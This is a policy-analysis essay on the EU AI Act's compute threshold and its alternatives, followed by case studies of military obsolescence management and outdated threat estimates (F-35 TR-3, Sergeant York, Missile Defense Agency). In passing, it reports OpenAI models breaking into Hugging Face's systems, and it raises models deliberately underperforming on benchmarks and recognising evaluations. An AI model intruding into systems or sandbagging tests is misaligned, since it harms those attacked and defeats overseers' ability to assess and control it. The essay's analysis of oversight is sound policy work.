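Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance is also falling by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level. Even at the low end, a user with a fixed budget can buy 81 times as much work of the same quality after two years. The user can spend this on extra attempts at a task, which help most when the user can check the answer, as when looking for a way into a computer system. These figures do not measure how much more capable any one model becomes.

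Distillation is probably the hardest to capture in a compute count. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can acquire much of its skill with a fraction of the compute. DeepSeek tried this on a model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47% on the same mathematics contest after direct reinforcement learning, and 73% when trained instead on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate such examples, but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the large model.

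Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are likely below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP because of their size, while Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, is on the list at exactly 10<sup>25</sup>.

Larger training runs still tend to produce better models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was widely considered disappointing for its size, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale up pre-training is not over. Compute is still a fair guide to which companies are at the frontier, but it predicts the ranking of individual models poorly.

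### What 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is worth after three years

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and a developer in 2023 needed exactly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to reach some dangerous capability.

| Year | FLOP needed for the 2023 capability | What 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP achieves, in 2023 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
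| 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer needs only one twenty-seventh as much after three years. A model just under the threshold in 2026 can then be as capable as one that would have needed 27 times the threshold in 2023. With a twofold annual fall the factor is 8, and with a fivefold fall it is 125. The example leaves out distillation and computation at the time of use, both of which would widen the gap.

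To keep covering models with 2023-level capability, a regulator would therefore have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. But the Act aims at the most advanced models, which now use more training compute. The threshold was originally about half of GPT-4's training compute. Setting it at half of the largest known training run today would mean raising it 25-fold, to about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

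These two updates differ by a factor of more than 600, and most of the disagreement about revision is about which one the EU should choose. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, such as write a recipe for a pathogen, it is no safer after a better model comes out.

The Commission's explanation of the rules lists "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" among the reasons why the set of systemic-risk models may change. Society could plausibly adapt to cyberattacks, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Adaptation is less plausible for biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take much longer to build than a model takes to spread.

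### Raise it, lower it or keep it

France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, estimated at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a number, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 exceed 10<sup>26</sup>, and the figure for Opus 4 is speculative. A tenfold increase, to 10<sup>26</sup>, would have put nearly all the models of mid-2025 below the threshold, including Mistral's and some that were then in very wide use.

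The better argument for raising the threshold is that the AI Office has limited staff to oversee a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028.

But a higher threshold would soon be outdated. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so it would catch up with a tenfold increase in roughly 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, close to the number above 10<sup>25</sup> in mid-2025, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80, so the timing is uncertain, but the count rises quickly in every scenario.

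The EU could avoid repeatedly raising its threshold by tying it to the largest training run so far, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computation. Historically, about three notable models a year have met that test, and Epoch's median projection for 2030 is 11. The list would stay manageable, but models would drop off it as competitors trained larger ones, even if the older models were no safer than before. Regulators would also need to know how much computation the largest run used, which companies often keep secret.

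Those who favour a lower threshold put more weight on efficiency gains. In 2025, the recommendations on intolerable risk already treated 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as the most cautious choice. Later evidence strengthens the concern that dangerous capabilities reach cheaper models quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had cyber capabilities that the best closed models had reached only six to seven months earlier.

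Lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could bring in hundreds of models today, most of them harmless. Epoch had already identified at least 324 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by May 2025. The lower threshold would also sit just above 10<sup>23</sup>, the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose, so the systemic-risk category would lose most of its purpose.

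AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and other experts support revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, Bertuzzi reported in July 2025. The Act already contains a rebuttal procedure, so a new mechanism would help only if it were clearer or faster. A predictable test, such as a published benchmark score below which a model drops out of the category, would let the EU keep a low threshold without burdening every developer above it. The test would not address capable models below the compute threshold, so the EU would also need to make more use of its power to designate them.

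CERRE goes further, doubting that training compute is a sufficient or even necessary criterion for judging risk. Epoch's list partly supports this view. It includes the video generators Sora and Veo, but Epoch searched for biology models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and found none. A specialised biology model may fall outside the rules for general-purpose AI anyway, but the example shows that training compute is a poor guide to the kind of harm a model can do.

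The Commission has not chosen among these positions. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states in September on updating the threshold, and it preferred to keep this separate from its broader simplification of digital rules. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, and further work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside.

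In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. There has been no sign of a commitment since, and the threshold apparently remains at 10<sup>25</sup> as of early December 2026. The Commission can change it without new legislation, so the obstacle is probably deciding whether to raise or lower it, and a wish to give companies stable rules just as enforcement begins.

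### Measuring something else

One alternative to compute is the number of users, which the Act already lists as a criterion for designation. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out for the Joint Research Centre how to measure it. Providers would report each month how many people use a model directly, through a chatbot or through other software. Under the suggested scale, as summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers with a few thousand users would not have to report, and models with millions of users could face extra oversight.

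Most companies already track user numbers, which reflect harms that compute misses. A mediocre model with a slight political bias could influence public opinion if tens of millions of people consulted it every day. The researchers acknowledge that a measure based on users would bring more providers under the rules and require regulators to develop expertise in problems such as misinformation.

The number of users is a much worse guide to catastrophic misuse or loss of control, because these can happen with one user or none. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. That model's user count would have been at or near zero. A compute threshold can cover such a model before anyone outside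 the company has access to it if the law applies to internal use, and Andrš argues that it may.

American states have combined compute thresholds with revenue thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It reserves the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

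Revenue is easy to audit and identifies the companies that can best afford to comply, which addresses the French and German concern. A revenue threshold also keeps a large company's duties in place when the company finds a more efficient way to train, as long as at least one of its models remains above the compute threshold. But revenue does not indicate how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory with no product could build a very dangerous system and keep its revenue below $500 million for years. Because the figure is a fixed amount of money, it will also become outdated as the industry grows.

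Capability evaluations come closest to measuring what the law is concerned with. Using them would not require changing the Act's basic structure, because Article 51 already allows the Commission to classify a model using benchmarks and other technical tools. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to do this.

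The researchers would collect the scores of many models on a varied set of benchmarks, then apply principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation among models. This reduces dozens of results to one or a few numbers, and a regulator could classify any model that scored close enough to the leaders. The score would reflect gains from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation, and could reflect gains from extra computation at the time of use if the testers allowed for it.

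A general score has weaknesses too. Two models with the same average may differ greatly in their knowledge of virology, so the regulator would still need specific tests for dangerous skills. Developers can train for the benchmarks, and if a high score brings legal duties, they have a reason to make a model perform badly on them. The score is also available only after training, which supports Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter and then using tests to determine which duties apply.

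The newest proposal came from OpenAI on 30 November 2026. Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

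Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A better model has a lower perplexity. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time.

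Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it falls when a more efficient algorithm makes a model better at prediction, however little computation the developer used. It is also a single number that takes little computation to calculate, and unlike most benchmarks, it has no top score that every model can reach.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

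The last objection to using perplexity in a rule is the most serious. Pre-training directly rewards accurate prediction, while reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks and can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A laboratory at the perplexity limit could therefore stop improving pre-training and put its compute into reinforcement learning. A perplexity threshold would account for efficiency gains in pre-training, but like a compute threshold, it would miss the effects of tools and of extra computation at the time of use. It might handle reinforcement learning worse than a compute threshold, which at least counts the operations used in that training.

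## How do armed forces support systems whose parts go out of production?

Armed forces use weapons that contain thousands of parts, any of which can go out of production. They deal with this through obsolescence management, which means predicting and handling the loss of parts, software or suppliers during a system's life. Regulators in Washington and Brussels have had a similar problem keeping a single number up to date.

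### Why weapons outlive their electronics

Planes, trains and railway networks stay in service for 30 years or more, but their components have life cycles of about 18 months or less, according to *A New Hybrid Approach for Identifying Obsolescence Features* (2024). The F-35 fighter has a planned life cycle of 77 years, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). About 51 component life cycles of 18 months would fit into that time.

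Military buyers can do little to keep old chips in production. Makers of phones and computers buy far more chips, and manufacturers drop an old chip when those customers move on. A weapons program can't simply fit the newer chip, because the new one may need a different voltage, different software or more cooling. Engineers also have to retest the changed equipment before anyone relies on it in combat.

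The US Defense Department calls the problem "diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages". The Defense Standardization Program Office's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* includes raw materials and software in the definition, so the problem also arises when a vendor ends support for an operating system. Losing a supplier causes trouble only when the stock of a part has run out and one breaks or the factory needs one for a new aircraft.

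### The Pentagon's six steps

The department had no policy document devoted to obsolescence between 1976 and November 2020, according to the Defense Standardization Program Journal's *Parts and Material Lifecycle Management* (2021). Staff instead followed a guidebook, SD-22, which the department still updates. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) describes the latest edition, dated 6 January 2026, as intentionally limited. That edition revises the description of the plan that each program must write and adds guidance on equipment sold to foreign militaries.

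The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) lists the guidebook's six steps as prepare, identify, assess, analyze, implement and strategize. The Department of Defense's binding manual, *Management of Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2022), describes the first five in detail.

To prepare, the office that runs a weapons program forms a team of engineers, logistics staff and contractors, writes a plan and secures a budget. According to the manual, the office should do this before the review of the system's requirements, while designers can still avoid parts nearing the end of production. The team also needs the bill of materials, a list of every part and its manufacturer. The contractor usually holds this list, so the government has to ask for it in the contract.

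In the second step, the team identifies which parts are going out of production. It concentrates on parts that affect safety, are critical to the mission or would be expensive to replace. Parts that are quick to replace can wait until someone needs one. The team contacts manufacturers, collects their discontinuation notices and uses software that forecasts when production will end. Any branch of the department that finds a problem must share it with the others within ten business days.

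Next, the team assesses whether the loss matters by comparing the stock on hand with expected demand until the weapon retires or a planned upgrade removes the part. Often there is enough. In *DMSMS & Parts Management Programs*, Brown (2024), the department's program manager for obsolescence, presented 8,358 cases, half of which needed no action.

The assessment also produces a forecast for the whole system. Brown's sample forecast for a ship's computer network gives a score for each year from 2023 to 2033, and higher scores apparently mean worse shortages. The network's overall score rises from 0.43 to 1.49 by 2028 and then jumps to 3.52 in 2029, so the best time for an upgrade is probably just before 2029.

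If the loss matters, the team analyzes the possible remedies and compares their costs. It also chooses the level at which to act. When several chips on one circuit board are going out of production, a new board may be cheaper than a separate solution for each chip. Implementing the remedy then involves finding the money, testing the new part and correcting the bill of materials so that the next search starts from an accurate list.

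The sixth step, strategize, takes place throughout the other five and is meant to coordinate these repairs with the program's larger upgrades. The Defense Standardization Program Journal distinguishes technology refreshment, a periodic planned update that keeps the necessary parts available, from technology insertion, which adds technology to improve performance. Either project can replace parts that are going out of production at little extra cost, if its planners know which parts those are.

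Armed forces often don't coordinate parts replacement with upgrades, because different teams handle them. The parts team may pay for a new version of a component that an upgrade is about to remove. Upgrade planners may postpone a project without knowing that the parts team was counting on it, and the program then needs a separate repair.

### What the remedies cost

*New DMSMS Resolutions* (Mandelbaum and Patterson, 2022), written for the Pentagon, estimates the average cost of eleven remedies for out-of-production parts. The times below come from the Defense Department's manual and draw on 39,535 cases.

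| Remedy | What the program does | Average cost | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved item | Uses another part that engineers have already approved | $1,179 | 179 |
| Life-of-need buy | Buys enough of the old part to last as long as needed | $5,999 | 187 |
| Simple substitute | Fits an existing part that needs little testing | $14,418 | 136 |
| Complex substitute | Fits a part with different specifications, after more testing | $29,126 | 225 |
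| Extended production | Pays the supplier to continue | $29,197 | 440 |
| Repair or reclamation | Restores used parts or takes them from old equipment | $74,524 | 265 |
| New source | Finds another manufacturer to make the same part | $301,967 | 190 |
| Design refreshment | Develops a new version from existing technical data | $879,821 | 190 |
| Redesign of the next assembly | Redesigns the board or box that holds the part | $1,252,706 | 301 |
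| Redevelopment | Recreates the part without technical data | $1,915,676 | 190 |
| System replacement | Redesigns or replaces a whole system or subsystem | $11,792,758 | 644 |

The costs exclude the price of the parts, so a life-of-need buy, the final bulk purchase before production ends, is much more expensive than it looks here. Most of the figures come from a survey conducted in 2013 and 2014, and some are very uncertain. In an earlier version published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the average cost of repair was $65,015, with a 95% confidence interval from $21,300 to $108,700.

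Mandelbaum and Patterson had few data points for a new source, design refreshment and redevelopment, and relied partly on engineering judgement. The manual gives the same time for all three, probably because older records did not separate them. The times also include waiting, because a team with five years' warning may leave a case open.

The table is still good enough to show orders of magnitude. Of Brown's 8,358 cases, 59 ended in the redesign of an assembly or a larger system. Those 59 were 1.4% of the cases that needed any action, but at the average costs above, they would account for about 86% of the total cost, excluding the price of parts and 55 cases with no listed cost. Obsolescence management therefore saves money mainly by preventing a small number of redesigns.

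Early warning should help with this, because the cheapest remedies disappear first. A program can place a final order if it learns of a discontinuation in advance, but not if it finds out only when a purchase fails. Evidence for the size of the benefit is weaker. Brown reported in 2021 that about 7% of obsolescence problems involve redesign, so the later sample may come from unusually well-run programs. The naval base at Keyport, Washington, reported avoiding $130 million in costs by acting early on some 3,500 cases, but that figure depends on assumptions about which remedies the programs would have needed if they had noticed later.

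Designers can also reduce the need for the expensive remedies. In a modular open system, modules connect through published interfaces, so a program can replace one module, perhaps with another company's product, without changing the others. The aim is to keep a change at the top of the table, where it affects one part rather than the next assembly or the whole system. The Defense Standardization Program Office (2026) has issued a guide to choosing standards for such designs. Designers have to plan for modularity early, because adding it to a finished weapon would itself be a major redesign.

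### When to redesign

Suppose a manufacturer announces the last production run of a part, and no substitute exists. The program can redesign the equipment now, or buy a stock of parts and redesign later. Buying for more years costs more today, but it postpones the redesign, and money that the program does not have to spend yet is worth something. In 1998 G. Zell Porter of Boeing published a model of this trade-off. With constant demand, a simple version is:

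total cost = P × N × Y + R / (1 + d)<sup>Y</sup>

P is the price of the part, N is the number needed each year, Y is the number of years until the redesign, R is what the redesign would cost today and d is the annual discount rate. The first term rises with each year of delay and the second falls. The total is lowest where one more year of parts costs exactly as much as one more year's delay saves:

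Y = ln(R × ln(1 + d) / (P × N)) / ln(1 + d)

If the result is zero or negative, the program should redesign at once.

If a part costs $200 and 250 are needed each year, a year's supply costs $50,000. This example also assumes that the redesign costs $1.25 million, about the average for the next assembly, and that the discount rate is 8%.

| Years until redesign | Parts bought now | Redesign, in today's money | Total |
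|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 4 | $200,000 | $919,000 | $1,119,000 |
| 8 | $400,000 | $675,000 | $1,075,000 |
| 12 | $600,000 | $496,000 | $1,096,000 |
| 16 | $800,000 | $365,000 | $1,165,000 |

The formula puts the best time to redesign at 8.5 years, which saves 14% compared with redesigning immediately. The exact date matters little, because redesigning in any year from 6 to 12 costs within about 2% of the minimum. Storage matters more, since if keeping a part costs 5% of its price each year, the best time is earlier, between five and six years.

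A late redesign is a bigger problem. If the program buys nine years' worth of parts and the redesign takes three years longer than planned, the program will be 750 parts short, and nobody will be making them any more. Buying those 750 at the start would have added $150,000, or 14% of the total cost. The formula does not include this reserve because it assumes the redesign will be ready on time.

Porter's model also considers one part at a time, whereas a real refresh replaces many. *Forecasting Technology Insertion Concurrent with Design Refresh Planning* (Singh, 2004), a doctoral thesis supervised by Peter Sandborn at the University of Maryland, extends a planning method called MOCA to handle many parts. The extended method looks for the best dates for a series of refreshes and decides which parts to replace at each one, including parts that are still available but worth upgrading. Because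 dates and costs are uncertain, it runs many simulations with randomly varied inputs. Singh tried it on a navigation unit from a class of US Navy ships.

These models minimise cost, but *A New Hybrid Approach for Identifying Obsolescence Features* argues that the best choice can also depend on the number of remaining suppliers, the time available and the reliability of the solution. For a fighter aircraft, the time available may matter more than the cost.

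### The F-35's Technology Refresh 3

Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, is a $1.9 billion set of new hardware and software for the F-35. It provides more processing power and memory than its predecessor, Technology Refresh 2. The aircraft needs both for much of Block 4, a larger modernisation program that adds weapons, better radar and technology to avoid collisions. Despite its name, TR-3 is largely a technology insertion by the Pentagon's definitions, because its main purpose is to improve performance.

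GAO traces the delays to three components. The supplier of the central processor started deliveries before the design was mature, and its processors arrived late, in smaller numbers than planned and with quality problems. By July 2025, program officials considered the processor mature and no longer a cause of delay. The software was unstable on the ground and in flight, which affected the radar and cockpit displays, and test pilots found that it did not start reliably. The third component, a set of sensors that shows the pilot the surroundings and detects missiles, was still in testing in 2025.

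Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, kept producing aircraft in the meantime. From July 2023 the US armed services refused to accept new jets until TR-3 worked, so the company parked them at its own facilities. A year later the program faced having more than 100 aircraft in storage, which it considered too risky, so it began accepting jets that could not fight, for use in training, and withheld about $5 million per jet. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 such jets.

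All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Program officials named TR-3 as the main reason, though the factory was also short of other parts, such as the flap on the front of the wing. In February 2025 the last stage of the production line had more than 4,000 parts shortages, twice the historical average, and over 1,600 of them involved the new TR-3 hardware.

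GAO reported in September 2025 that the first combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 were expected in 2026, three years behind schedule. Block 4 is even further behind. In 2018 the program planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026, but it now plans to deliver only some of them, in 2031 at the earliest, and has postponed or dropped the rest. Block 4's estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021. TR-3 is only partly responsible, because the program also changed the scope of Block 4 several times and included technology that was not ready.

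Some of the F-35's postponed capabilities need a better engine. The upgrades require more electrical power and cooling than the program projected, so the engine works harder and wears out sooner. Officials estimate that this adds $38 billion to the program's lifetime cost. Open interfaces would not have prevented this, since a new module can fit its connector and still need more cooling than the aircraft can supply.

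The Pentagon's guidance recommends combining a refresh with an upgrade, which usually saves money. But in the F-35 program, new capabilities and new aircraft both depended on a single project, so both were delayed when it ran late. GAO partly blames the decision to plan for high production rates before TR-3 was ready. The program might have avoided parking aircraft by fitting the old processor until the new one worked, if it could still get enough of the old parts. That would have required the kind of reserve that Porter's formula leaves out.

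The program had apparently also spent too little on testing. Once it was clear that Lockheed would not earn its bonuses for on-time delivery, officials redirected more than $100 million of that money to software laboratories. They spent a similar amount on repairs, TR-3 hardware, the sensor system and test equipment.

### What AI oversight can borrow

An AI developer or regulator could make a bill of materials for each safety requirement, listing the assumptions it depends on. For a model that another AI system monitors, the list might include readable reasoning, recent results from jailbreak tests and limits on who can access the weights. Someone would estimate when each assumption is likely to fail and watch for early signs, as the Pentagon's teams do with discontinuation notices. The same process would cover evaluations that become less useful as models learn to recognise or master them.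 Half of Brown's cases needed no action, so many of these checks could be brief.

Modularity is also useful for AI safety requirements. A developer should be able to replace the jailbreak evidence in a safety case without rewriting the argument about monitoring. Similarly, if a law refers to a separate technical standard instead of naming a unit such as MTOPS, officials can replace the standard without amending the law.

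The F-35 is a reason to budget for testing capacity and for keeping the old safeguard running until the new one is shown to work. A developer should also decide in advance what to do with a finished model if its new safeguards are late. It could restrict the model to low-risk uses, much as the armed services used unfinished jets for training. But the Pentagon changed its acceptance rule only when aircraft were piling up, and a company with an expensive model waiting for release would feel similar pressure to accept weaker safeguards.

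Losing a part makes a military system impossible to support, but a spare on the shelf still does what it did when the program bought it. The analogy to AI fails here because a safeguard in perfect working order can become inadequate when the model it restrains becomes more capable. Developers therefore cannot make a final bulk purchase of safeguards that will still be strong enough in five years.

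Outdated AI safeguards are also harder to notice than obsolete parts. A program that never looks for obsolete parts will still find out when nobody can fill its order, but an outdated safeguard gives no such signal. The Pentagon can reasonably wait for a problem to appear when parts are cheap and quick to replace, but the same policy would be reckless for protections against catastrophic misuse.

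AI oversight would also have to work faster than the military replaces parts. Even a simple substitute part takes the Pentagon about four and a half months on average, long enough for some open models to catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks. The problem for AI oversight is closer to that of a weapon that has all its parts but faces an enemy whose capabilities have changed.

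## What happens when weapons are built against outdated estimates of the threat?

A weapon's requirements depend on an estimate of what the enemy can do. The range an anti-aircraft gun needs, for example, depends on how far away enemy aircraft are when they attack. If that distance grows while the gun is in development, the finished gun may satisfy its contract but have too little range to protect anyone.

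### How an estimate becomes a requirement

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) describes how the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops American defences against ballistic missiles, turns intelligence into design requirements. Its engineers use intelligence analysts' assessments of foreign missiles to build threat models, which are computer representations of how each missile would behave. They then combine the capabilities in selected models into a set of parameters called the threat space, and each radar or interceptor must handle its assigned part.

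The agency also uses the threat models to test its weapons and as the basis for the software that distinguishes warheads from decoys. An error in the original assessment can therefore affect the design, the software and the tests. Simulations may not reveal the error, because they contain it too.

Slow programs are more exposed to this problem. The average time to deliver a capability is over 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise because several programs have postponed important milestones without changing their delivery dates. A program that never updated its first threat estimate would deliver a weapon designed for the threat as it was 12 years earlier. In the 11 years from 2005 to 2016, the number of ballistic missile flight tests rose from about 70 a year to nearly 180.

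Programs can update their requirements, but a late change may mean redesigning the weapon. A redesign makes the program longer and gives the threat more time to change again.

### The Sergeant York

The US Army's Sergeant York, a tank chassis carrying a pair of radar-directed 40-millimetre guns, was meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army started the program in 1977 and planned to buy 614 of the vehicles for about $4 billion, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, when the Army had received only 64.

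At first sight, an improving enemy seems to have overtaken the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In the last operational tests, helicopters beyond the gun's range could still fire effectively on the troops it was protecting, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). The gun shot down too few helicopters, and the troops suffered large losses. Officials in Defense Secretary Weinberger's office concluded that the gun could not effectively meet the Soviet helicopter threat.

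But the Army probably knew about the longer-range missiles from the start. *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD*, a Federation of American Scientists page, gives the Soviet AT-6 helicopter missile as one reason the Army wanted to replace its older Vulcan gun. Russell Phillips' *An Ineffective System* says the Soviets had introduced the AT-6 by 1977 and puts its range at 5 kilometres, compared with 1.2 kilometres for the Vulcan. These are secondary sources, and GAO does not name the missile simulated in the tests. If it was the AT-6, the Army's estimate of the threat was not out of date, and its mistake was to choose a gun that could not reach a threat it already knew about.

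The gun also had problems that had nothing to do with missile range:

| Measure | Required | Result in 1985 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures, power and actuation system | 260 hours | 36 hours |
| Time between failures, whole gun | 37 hours | 21 hours (estimate) |
| Share of time available for operations | 90% | 64% at best, or 33% including waits for support |
| Average repair time | 0.5 to 1 hour, depending on the level of maintenance | 2 hours |

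The evaluators disagreed about how well the gun fought. The Army set a pass mark of 27 to 36 percent fewer friendly losses than with the Vulcan, and ran 51 valid trials of half an hour each. One Army centre doubted that 51 trials were enough, so it gave more weight to over 1,200 individual opportunities to engage aircraft, and found the gun ineffective. But the Army's official evaluation rated it significantly better than the Vulcan. The Pentagon's new Office of Operational Test and Evaluation looked at the same data and found only a marginal improvement.

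Weinberger accepted the second view. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* reports his explanation that the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over current weapons and was "not worth the additional cost".

Politics probably contributed to the cancellation too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986), the Army had told Weinberger that it could complete 263 guns for another $200 million, close to the expected cost of cancelling. An official close to the project thought the controversy had left Weinberger no choice. Some of that controversy may have rested on false stories. In *The Sergeant York gun*, Adam (1987) warns that the published stories are not necessarily all true, and mentions one in which the turret swung towards a stand full of officers.

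Missile range therefore explains part of the gun's poor performance against helicopters, but the gun's unreliability might have ended the program anyway. The Sergeant York is weak evidence about outdated threat estimates, though it better supports testing a weapon against a realistic enemy before producing it.

To save time, the Army had put off most realistic testing, so officials didn't learn how the gun performed in battlefield conditions until its fourth year of production. By then they had ordered 146 guns. The contract let them buy at fixed prices if they ordered by certain dates, and GAO found that this pressured them to continue despite known technical problems. The contractor's warranty did not help, because it covered the contract's specifications and not performance in a realistic battle. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested.

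Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* reported that cancelling the gun left the Army without a weapon to counter Soviet helicopters and high-performance aircraft. The Sergeant York was the third of four successive systems for this job that the United States cancelled over three decades. By FAS's count, the four cost more than $6.7 billion in total.

### The Missile Defense Agency's backlog

The Missile Defense Agency is a clearer case of outdated estimates, although there is less evidence of harm. When GAO reviewed it, the agency was waiting for new threat assessments of six countries to replace ones from 2014 to 2016. It had asked for the updates in 2016 and 2017 and expected them in 2019. Meanwhile, it had based design decisions for several weapons on the old assessments.

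GAO warned that those weapons could have gaps in their capabilities. Its public report omits the weapons' names and details of the threats they can handle because both are classified. The public record therefore shows that the agency relied on old estimates, but not that any interceptor would miss its target as a result.

The backlog had several causes:

- **More missiles to assess.** Analysts need months, and sometimes more than a year, to describe one missile in detail. In 2018 the agency's list of missiles on which it needed data had 119 entries.
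- **A change of system.** The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was replacing its old threat reports with a digital library, which took longer than it expected. It could not afford to produce both, so it began phasing out the old assessments before their replacements were ready.
- **Demanding requests.** The agency wanted updates every year, although Pentagon policy required them only every two years. It also preferred to get as much detail as possible, because it did not yet know what it would need.
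- **No overall ranking.** The agency ranked its requests about countries separately from its requests about missiles, although many of the same analysts handled both. They worked through requests in order of arrival, so an urgent one could wait behind a minor one.

The agency tried to fill the gaps with extra requests, which lengthened the queue.

GAO also found a problem that newer assessments would not have solved. Pentagon policy generally requires DIA to validate the threat models that programs use, but DIA had not validated any that the agency had built since 2004. Agency officials said intelligence analysts could not build models quickly enough, and that giving them the access they wanted was impractical. The analysts said they could validate another organisation's models only if they knew in detail how it had built them.

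A threat model that has not been independently validated may be biased as well as outdated. GAO reports that the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that supported the agency's modelling, warned that modellers can come under pressure to tailor the threat to whatever design is currently feasible. A weapon would then do well in simulations because its developers had, in effect, chosen the threat it was tested against. GAO did not show that this had happened. In some ground tests, independent evaluators could trace the agency's models to intelligence assessments, but in one recent test they could certify only some of the models.

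The agency could work this way because the Defense Department exempted it in 2002 from the normal process for setting requirements, partly so that it could adapt quickly as threats changed. The exemption also let it make important decisions about threats without consulting intelligence analysts, who were best placed to notice such changes. In 2010 JASON, a panel of scientific advisers, warned that the agency risked falling behind enemy countermeasures and recommended closer ties with defence intelligence.

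GAO made three recommendations, and the Defense Department agreed with all of them. The agency should rank its requests together and work out what extra resources the analysts needed. It should also involve the analysts in decisions about the threat space. The department should set up a way to validate the models.

GAO has since closed all three recommendations as implemented. The agency and the analysts now meet quarterly to compare priorities, and intelligence officials said in 2023 that the meetings had significantly improved coordination. In May 2022 they signed agreements on priorities and on building threat models together. In September 2024 the Pentagon ordered the agency to give analysts the information they needed to monitor threats to its Next Generation Interceptor.

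That order came more than five years after GAO's original classified report. GAO's account of the changes also describes new procedures but not their results, such as how old the current assessments are or how many models DIA has validated.

### How often is the estimate to blame?

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), published in June, reviews six programs as examples of waste:

| Program | What happened |
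|---|---|
| Army augmented-reality headset | Nearly 10,000 units fell short of soldiers' needs and will go into storage |
| GPS ground control system | Cancelled after more than 13 years and $7 billion because officials doubted it would deliver enough in time |
| Sentinel nuclear missile | Estimated cost rose by nearly $35 billion, to more than $129 billion |
| Constellation frigate | Navy ordered six ships before finishing the design, then stopped work on four |
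| F-35 fighter | Original development finished over a decade late |
| Ticonderoga cruisers | Navy spent $1.84 billion on four ships that it retired before they could deploy again |

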